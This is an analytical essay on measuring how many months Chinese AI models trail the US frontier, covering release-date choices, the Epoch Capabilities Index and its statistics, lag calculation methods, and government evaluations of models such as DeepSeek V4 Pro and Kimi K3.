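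In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the company released a new model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was for a few trusted partners. scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 was about as capable overall as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the early version of Mythos Preview.

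A Chinese match for Mythos Preview could therefore have three different lags. Counting from 9 June would measure how long it took for ordinary users to get a comparable Chinese model, and counting from 7 April would measure how long it took for a Chinese developer to announce one. The February date is useful only if we know when the Chinese laboratory first used its model internally. For that reason scaling01 chose 7 April, noting that nobody knows when all the other models were available inside their companies.

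If we compare general release dates, China could come first in skills that Anthropic withholds from the public. In September 2026, Anthropic's security researchers reported tests of attacks that take control of a running program. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of trials and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, had never succeeded. If a later Chinese model matches Mythos Preview and its developer releases it without strong safeguards, the public will have a Chinese system with this skill before it has Anthropic's, even though Anthropic built one first.

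### Do Chinese laboratories wait as long?

The gap between release dates matches the gap between completion dates only if Chinese and Western laboratories hold their models back for equally long. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks they don't. In *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, published there in November 2025, he argued that Chinese laboratories release their models "way faster". He guessed that Anthropic takes longest, sometimes months, with OpenAI somewhere in between.

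This is plausible, because a follower's new model soon looks dated if the frontier is moving quickly. Its developer therefore has good reason to publish at once, while a company with the best model in the world can wait with less risk. But Lambert gives no internal dates for any Chinese model, so his view is an expert's impression, and we can't use it to work out how many weeks to add. CogView doesn't help much either, because its team spent at least part of the time between the first working version and publication building the full model.

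Chinese practice may also be changing. Willison reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026, it promised to publish the weights only after "necessary safety hardening". Subscribers could already use the model, so the delay would lengthen only a lag measured by the release of weights.

The effect of unequal waiting is simple to work out:

public lag = internal lag + Chinese wait − Western wait

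The internal lag is the time between the two laboratories having equally good models. Each laboratory's wait is the time from having its model to the public date. Suppose the public lag is seven months, the Western laboratory waited six weeks and the Chinese one waited two. The internal lag is then about eight months, because the Western laboratory waited four weeks longer. scaling01 similarly suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the lag. If the Chinese laboratory had waited longer, the internal lag would be shorter than the public lag.

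An extra month is small compared with the differences caused by the choice of standard, and it would leave a seven-month lag within the usual six to twelve. Changes in the waiting time are a more serious problem because they can look like changes in the lag. If Western laboratories began waiting three months instead of one, and nothing else changed, the public lag would shrink by two months and Chinese developers would seem to be catching up.

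scaling01 suspected in July 2026 that something like this explained Kimi K3's apparent success, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they were unsure what the law would let them release. He offered no internal dates to support this, and without them a longer Western wait is hard to tell apart from real Chinese progress. If more companies published the date of first internal use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, outsiders could check.

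## How a difference in scores becomes a lag in months

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so choosing the right dates isn't enough to measure a lag. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored above OpenAI's o1-mini and below OpenAI's o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To turn that position into a lag, we need a scale that covers all three models and a rule for deciding when the frontier passed R1's score. Depending on the rule, R1 was from one month to more than four months behind.

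### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long. Strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy test and weak ones get almost nothing on a hard test, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using models that were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one. Those models' results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so models tested on only one can be placed on the same scale.

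Their equation predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point, and is shallower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

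On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12 per cent, one at 140 should score 50 per cent, and one at 150 should score 88 per cent. Raising capability from 140 to 142 adds ten percentage points, while raising it from 155 to 157 adds only one and a half. We can't read a lag directly from a percentage score, because the same improvement in capability changes the score much more in the middle of a test's range than near the top.

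Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted its estimates to minimize the total squared error between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The program had no information about release dates or training computation, so the steady rise in estimated capability over time came from the scores.

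The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding five to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between them. When the institute launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks and leaves out any model with fewer than four results.

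### What the fit assumes

The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say they assumed this for simplicity and admit that it is "of course not the case". Anthropic's Claude models did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An ECI lag is therefore an overall lag, and a Chinese laboratory that had concentrated on coding would have a shorter lag in coding than overall.

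A LessWrong post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tries to replace the single capability with four, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. A Chinese model could then lead on two capabilities and trail on two, and there would be no single lag to report. But the single-capability version predicts well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Where Ho and colleagues had more than 40 scores for a benchmark, the equation accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average.

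Another assumption is that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has this property, and compares the ECI to IQ. This objection weakens some methods of calculating a lag, but not those that use only the order of the scores, which doesn't depend on points being equal.

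Google DeepMind, whose models compete for the top of the index, paid for the research and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so readers who doubt the result can rerun the fit.

### Where the intervals come from

Epoch AI uses bootstrapping to calculate an interval for each ECI score. It draws results at random from its table of benchmark scores until it has a new table of the same size, in which some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the statistical model to the new table and repeats the process many times. If an AI model's estimated capability varies widely between refits, its score depends heavily on a few results. R1's score is 139.7, with a 90 per cent interval from 137.3 to 140.8.

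The intervals reflect chance in which results exist. They don't cover problems that affect the whole table, such as developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, that would make the measured Chinese lag shorter than the real one.

Refitting the scores with new data also changes the scores of old models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data and 140.6 by September 2026. Over a similar period, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from the 145.3 used in the o3 example above to 143.8. All the scores in a calculation must therefore come from the same edition of the table. The scores below come from the 1 September 2026 edition unless otherwise noted.

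### Looking back and looking forward

scaling01 distinguishes two ways of defining how far behind China is. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Released models are enough to calculate the backward-looking lag, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower reaches that level.

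The two lags can differ widely on the same day. Looking back, DeepSeek's R1 was about 2.7 months behind the frontier when it was released on 20 January 2025, by a calculation shown below. The frontier model that day was OpenAI's o1, with a score of 142.67. No Chinese model reached that score until about six months later, when Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 on 25 July 2025.

If both sides improve at steady rates, the relationship is simple:

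backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ leader's speed

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ follower's speed

Suppose the gap is 7 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10. The leader had the follower's current score 6 months ago, so the backward-looking lag is 6 months. The follower will need 8.4 months to reach the leader's current score, which is the forward-looking lag. The two lags are equal only when both sides gain points at the same rate.

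The popular figure of six to twelve months is a forward-looking lag, counted from the day of the Western result, while Epoch AI's average of seven months is backward-looking. The two figures roughly agree, but they would be certain to agree only if the lag were constant.

### DeepSeek-R1 by hand

There are three common ways to calculate the backward-looking lag, and R1 is a good example because its score fell almost exactly between those of two frontier models. The scores are from Epoch AI.

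| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 |

**Bracketing** estimates the lag from the release dates of the nearest frontier models below and above the follower. R1 beat o1-mini, which came out 130 days before it, but didn't beat o1, which came out 34 days before it. Its lag was therefore between 1.1 months (the lag if it had been as good as o1) and 4.3 months (the lag if it had been only as good as o1-mini).

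A bracket is easy to check against release dates, and it depends only on the order of the scores, so the objection about unequal points doesn't apply. But its width depends on how often the leading companies release models. If two frontier models appear a week apart, the bracket will be a week wide even when the follower's score is little better than a guess.

**Interpolation** picks a point inside the bracket. R1 scored 3.08 points above o1-mini and o1 scored 6.03 points above it, so R1 was 51 per cent of the way from o1-mini to o1. OpenAI released the two models 96 days apart, and 51 per cent of that is 49 days, which gives a date of 31 October 2024, counting from o1-mini's release. That is 81 days before R1, a lag of 2.7 months. Combining R1's score from an older edition, 139.33, with the other two scores from this one would give 2.9 months.

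Interpolation gives a convenient single number, but no company had a public model at R1's level on 31 October. The method assumes that the frontier rose smoothly between two releases, but outsiders saw only a jump in December. It also assumes that each point of score represents the same amount of improvement.

The **trend line** method compares lines fitted through many releases instead of comparing individual releases. The analyst fits one line to the American models that set records and another to the Chinese ones, then measures how many months apart the lines reach the same score. One Chinese model isn't enough for a line, but we can compare R1's score of 139.72 with the frontier line. The line that Epoch AI fitted to frontier models since September 2024 climbs 14 points a year and passes R1's score in mid-November, 2.2 months before R1's release.

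Trend lines are useful mainly because one lucky or badly timed release can't move them much. They also show whether the two sides are converging, which a single bracket can't do. But the answer depends on which models the analyst includes, where the line starts and what shape it has. A straight line also hides sudden changes of pace. The line used here for R1 includes models released up to June 2026, so nobody could have drawn it in January 2025.

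A bracket with an interpolated value inside it best summarizes the lag for a single new model. Trend lines are better for comparing two countries over a year or more.

### What an error of two points does

An error in points becomes an error in months once we know how fast the frontier is moving:

error in months = 12 × error in points ÷ points gained per year

If scores rise 14 points a year, an error of 2 points changes the lag by 12 × 2 ÷ 14, or about 1.7 months. Errors of this size are normal. If we interpolate from the two ends of R1's interval instead of its central score, the lag ranges from 2.1 to 3.9 months, even if the scores of o1-mini and o1 are exactly right.

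The same error in scores changes the estimated lag more when the frontier is advancing slowly. Epoch AI estimates that progress was only about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an error of 2 points would have changed the lag by four months. The scores from that period are also less certain. GPT-4's 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. This index therefore measures a Chinese lag behind GPT-4 much less precisely than the lag of a model released in 2026.

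### Kimi K3 on two indices

Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3 when Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, so scaling01 estimated its ECI score himself. He first converted Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted score from a company that compares models, to an ECI score of 158.3. He then ran the ECI method on results from Epoch AI and Moonshot for a small set of benchmarks, which gave 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

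That preliminary score put Kimi K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Interpolating between the two models gave 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 had scored barely higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. His two fitted trend lines, which never met, were 6.1 months apart.

Epoch AI has since given Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. scaling01 had expected his preliminary score to be more accurate than the converted one, but the converted score was closer. Kimi K3 is still bracketed by the same two OpenAI models, but its interpolated lag falls to 4.9 months.

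| Score used | Bracket | Interpolated lag | Trend lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary ECI, 155.5 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 5.3 months | 6.1 months, between two lines |
| Epoch AI's ECI, 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 4.9 months | 5.1 months, from Kimi K3 to the frontier line |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 1.5 months | 2.9 months, between two curves |

The two ECI figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. scaling01 measured his 6.1 months from a line fitted to several Chinese models, and he acknowledged that this could be unfair to Kimi K3 if it had really broken the trend. The 5.1-month figure starts from Kimi K3's own score. Refitting his line with Kimi K3's higher score would shorten his estimate, but by less than the month and a half that 1.8 points correspond to, because Kimi K3 is only one of the models that determine the line.

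The bracket for Kimi K3 is narrow only because OpenAI released two record-setting models four weeks apart, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Interpolating from the ends of Kimi K3's interval gives a lag of 3.8 to 7.3 months. The bracket also depends on taking all the scores from the same edition. GPT-5.3 Codex has 156.2 in the September 2026 table, so comparing Kimi K3's preliminary 155.5 with that table would place it below GPT-5.3 Codex and give a bracket of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

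The Artificial Analysis figures are shorter for a different reason. The lag is calculated the same way as for the ECI, so the difference must come from what each index measures. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the bracket runs back to releases from late May and early June. scaling01 also found that the Chinese curve on this index would pass the American one in late 2027.

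All of these lags are measured on the day of release, when they are shortest. Until a better Chinese model appears, the backward-looking lag grows by a day every day. On 1 September 2026 Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, and its interpolated lag had grown from 4.9 to 6.4 months. The seven-month average for Chinese models covers every day, including those between releases. A release-day lag will usually be below that average even when nothing has changed, so journalists who compare the two will repeatedly conclude, wrongly, that China is catching up.

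### When will China match Mythos Preview?

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would equal Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. He extended the Chinese trend line to Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. The line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, so the estimated lag is eleven months, with a 90 per cent band from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

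The band is too narrow because he held the target fixed at 161. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview, so he converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the result could be anywhere from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, that 8-point range equals about seven months of progress.

His forecasts for single companies also conflict with his forecast for the country. Extending Moonshot's line gives 23 December 2026, and extending Z.ai's gives 31 December, each a little under nine months after the announcement. Both dates are earlier than the one for China as a whole, which can't be right, since the best Chinese model is at least as good as either company's best. The forecasts differ because each line is fitted to a different set of models, and we can't tell from the data which set will predict best.

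Starting from Kimi K3's score instead of the trend line gives an even earlier date. Fable 5, which scaling01 considered about as capable as Mythos Preview, scores 162.5 in the September data, 5.2 points above Kimi K3. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, closing that gap would take four and a half months from July, so a Chinese model would catch up at the end of November 2026, just under eight months after Anthropic's announcement. This calculation assumes Kimi K3's score is entirely accurate, whereas the trend line treats much of its jump as luck. The central forecasts give a lag of roughly eight to eleven months, and each could be off by several months.

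### Why eight points can be four months

Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. These two figures seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months, and Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

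Epoch AI resolves uncertainty in favour of open models when it calculates the lag in months, but not when it calculates the gap in points. It calculates the gap in points by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best overall score for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaging the results.

To calculate the lag in months, the institute again takes each day's best open-weight model, then finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tests this by comparing the two models' scores in each of the bootstrap refits described above. The open model counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5 per cent of the refits, even if it loses all the others. When the institute instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

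The generous test therefore accounts for two of the nearly three missing months. At 14 points a year, two months is equivalent to giving the open models about 2.3 extra points. Rounding could explain the rest, since an average of 7.5 points would appear as 8 but correspond to 6.4 months.

Some tolerance is reasonable because scores are noisy, and requiring a strictly higher score would often make an equally good follower wait for its next release to count as caught up. But this particular tolerance grows with the noise. If evaluators have run only a few benchmarks on an open model, its score will vary more between refits, so it will come out ahead in more of them by chance and its lag will look shorter.

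Epoch AI instead uses a fixed tolerance of one point to compare China and the United States. That avoids the problem, but even one point can change the lag by nearly three months. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.06 in the September 2026 data. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scores 146.11, which is within one point, so it counts as a match after 6.7 months. Without the tolerance, the first match is Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, after 9.4 months.

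The open-weight lag is also hard to compare over time, and Epoch AI's two averages are not evidence that open models are falling further behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months since 2023, and it later described its 2026 figure of four months as slightly longer. The earlier figure averaged across levels of capability, while the later one averages across days. The earlier figure also had a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four.

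The open-weight lag is also different from the Chinese lag, because the two groups of models only partly overlap. For a while in 2024 the leading open model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time. In May 2026 the highest-scoring Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba kept private. The estimates that open models are four months behind and Chinese models seven come from different years and use different rules for a tie, so the difference between them is not evidence that China's closed models lower its average.

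## Why different tests give different lags

Evaluators who agree on the dates and the arithmetic can still disagree about the lag by months, because they give models different tasks and run them under different conditions. The best example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026. Within about three months, the company and two government institutes had published test results that imply lags of about two to eight months.

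DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concludes that V4 Pro was approximately three to six months behind the frontier. The comparisons with OpenAI's models imply a slightly shorter lag of 1.6 to 4.4 months, because V4 Pro fell between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, V4 Pro came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

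CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its own evaluation of V4 Pro a week after the model's release. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. It also said that, according to DeepSeek's data, the model performed as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old.

The gap between two months and eight depends on how CAISI read DeepSeek's benchmark scores. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* draws on the same technical report and stresses that DeepSeek compared V4 with models about half a year old. DeepSeek's stated lag of three to six months is closer to CAISI's eight than the two-month figure is.

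### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance instead of choosing them by their results. The nine benchmarks cover five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
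| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI built PortBench itself to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from ARC Prize, which keeps this set private, though a few outside parties may have seen it. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a university training site.

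To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler relative of the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

probability that model i solves task j = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

θ_i is the model's capability, δ_j is the task's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. CAISI fits the equation to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and leaves out the slope. It gives the five domains equal weight, and the benchmarks within a domain equal weight. It then converts capability into an Elo-style score on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. For the trend lines that date these scores, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

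When all models attempt the same tasks, a model's capability under this equation depends only on its weighted share of tasks solved, so we can work out roughly where V4 Pro fell behind Opus 4.6. Averaging the nine scores with CAISI's weights gives 63 per cent for V4 Pro and 71 per cent for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro was 17 points behind in abstract reasoning, 14 in cybersecurity and 10.5 in software engineering. It was half a point ahead in the sciences and nearly three points ahead in mathematics. If CAISI had tested only science and mathematics, its results would have agreed with the placement of V4 Pro near Opus 4.6.

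The choice of domains therefore explains much of this disagreement. Weighting the domains equally is also a judgement, since one set of puzzles counts as much as three mathematics competitions combined. CAISI's five domains also leave out work with very long documents, where DeepSeek reported beating Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks.

Developers have a reason to publish the tests that suit their models, and doing so makes the lag look shorter. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. scaling01 found no cybersecurity tests and no serious mathematics tests among the 35.

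The measured lag depends on the domain even when the evaluator has no commercial interest in the result. Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind on its overall index, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That test has only 60 photographs, but CAISI's table alone is strong evidence that the lag varies by domain.

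### CAISI's interest, and what outsiders can check

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI likely has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and it announced its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and warned of dangers to national security.

Much of the 2026 evaluation can be checked, however. Anyone with enough hardware can download V4 Pro and repeat the published tests. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-2 independently. According to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, ARC Prize's official scores are about 69 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.5. CAISI averages the puzzles differently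 and scored both American models about six points lower, so it doesn't seem to have inflated their results.

CAISI also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including the mathematics results. The 2025 announcement said DeepSeek's models were behind on cost, but in 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Readers have to take other parts on trust, because outsiders can't run PortBench and CAISI had yet to publish its full method. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them, although that benchmark accounts for a fifth of the total. CAISI's chart comparing its tests with DeepSeek's is selective, because the only CAISI tests it includes are ones on which V4 Pro fell behind. The eight-month estimate also includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well.

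The estimate is worth taking seriously mainly because people outside government get similar numbers. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, and the LessWrong post found eight to ten months for open models on unpublished tests. CAISI has a stake in the result, so its work is worth checking, but so far the checks haven't shown that it overstated the lag.

### Short tasks and long attacks

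Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only on cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the two models four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

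The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The one AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of cyber capability. V4 Pro's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of four to seven months understates it.

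| Tests of V4 Pro | Where it came | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, reasoning | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 1.6 to 4.4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, internal agent tasks | close to Opus 4.5 | about five months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | level with Opus 4.5 | five months |
| AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than seven months |
| CAISI, five domains | level with GPT-5 | about eight months |

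Long tasks probably lengthen the lag because small weaknesses compound. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't retry, it completes 32 steps in a row 19 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that falls to 3 per cent. But AISI ran few ranges and treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

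*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same weakness on long attacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes also tested models on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes gave no lag in months, and they called the results preliminary because they had run only a few benchmarks.

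AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its study. Using its four to seven months as the general Chinese lag, as a news report might, goes against that warning. CAISI's results support the warning, since V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but ahead of it in mathematics. AISI added that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

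### What a 3 per cent gap means

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage instead of in months. It uses LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that the gap was 15 per cent early in 2026, about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the June figure of 6 per cent. The October figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

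A shrinking percentage looks like catching up, but it can also come from a benchmark running out of difficult questions. The invented benchmark in the previous section, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, shows how. Suppose the leader gains 14 index points a year and the follower stays exactly six months behind:

| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score | Lag |
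|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 60% | six months |
| After 6 months | 80% | 50% | 38% | six months |
| After 12 months | 94% | 80% | 15% | six months |
| After 18 months | 99% | 94% | 4% | six months |

Between the last two rows, the gap falls from 15 per cent to 4 per cent, much as Bloomberg Intelligence's did, even though the follower's lag in time has not shrunk. The gap narrows because the leader's score is already close to the maximum.

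A benchmark's practical ceiling can be well below 100 if some of its questions are faulty or ambiguous, so LiveBench's top score of 83.4 may be closer to the maximum than it looks. With a ceiling of 85, the last row of the table would read 83.7 against 80.1, close to the real scores. The percentages therefore fit a constant lag as well as a shrinking one, though this doesn't show that LiveBench has such a ceiling or that Chinese models weren't catching up on it. To get a lag in months, Bloomberg Intelligence would need to find the first American model to score 81.1 on the same questions and compare its release date with V4.1 Flash's.

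Chinese models did much worse on other measures in the same months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the best Chinese model had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 65 for the best American one, a gap of 28 per cent. The models had changed since October, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Even so, gaps of 3 per cent and 28 per cent within a few weeks only make sense if the percentages mostly reflect the tests.

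In the middle of a benchmark's scale, a wide gap in scores can correspond to a short lag. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gave V4 Pro 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 63 per cent, but scores on that benchmark had been rising quickly. In the comments under *How far behind are open models*, one of the authors agreed that a V4 Pro score of about 40 per cent would match what closed models first reached in November 2025. That would be a lag of about five months.

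Ceilings therefore make a percentage gap look smaller than it should, but their effect on a lag in months is less predictable. On PUMaC 2024, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent, which is so close to full marks that nobody can tell whether the models are equally good or the questions are too easy to separate them. The shrinking of percentage gaps follows from arithmetic, but it is unknown how much of the change on LiveBench it explains.

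### Harder mathematics

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished research-level problems, tests models on harder mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an original set of 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

AIGazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, which summarises Epoch AI's results for models up to GPT-5.2, puts Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. The gap was clearer on the harder problems. In July 2026, scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro seven months earlier, so Kimi K3's lag was more than seven months on FrontierMath, compared with about five on the overall index.

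In mathematics, the best Chinese models look level with the frontier on competition problems but at least seven months behind on research problems. Both results can be true because a test on which every strong model scores above 90 per cent can't show a lead that exists only on harder problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its scores would be too high and the estimated Chinese lag too long. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 hidden problems (25 per cent) and three of the 28 visible ones (11 per cent). This is the only available check, and eight problems are too few to rule out such training, but the results show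 no sign of it.

### Published and unpublished questions

A model may do well on a published test because its developer trained it on the questions, a problem called contamination. This can happen by accident, since training data comes largely from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and answers. A developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble a famous test without using its questions. In both cases the score rises more than the model's general ability.

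*How far behind are open models* has the most direct comparison of public and private tests. It uses nine public and eight private benchmarks, with thresholds marked on each, usually every five percentage points. It measures about 110 lags, each the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open model did. Recent lags were roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

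The authors suspect that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or train towards the tests. They also think the lag on real work is probably even longer, because developers train on benchmark-like tasks in general, but they call this speculation.

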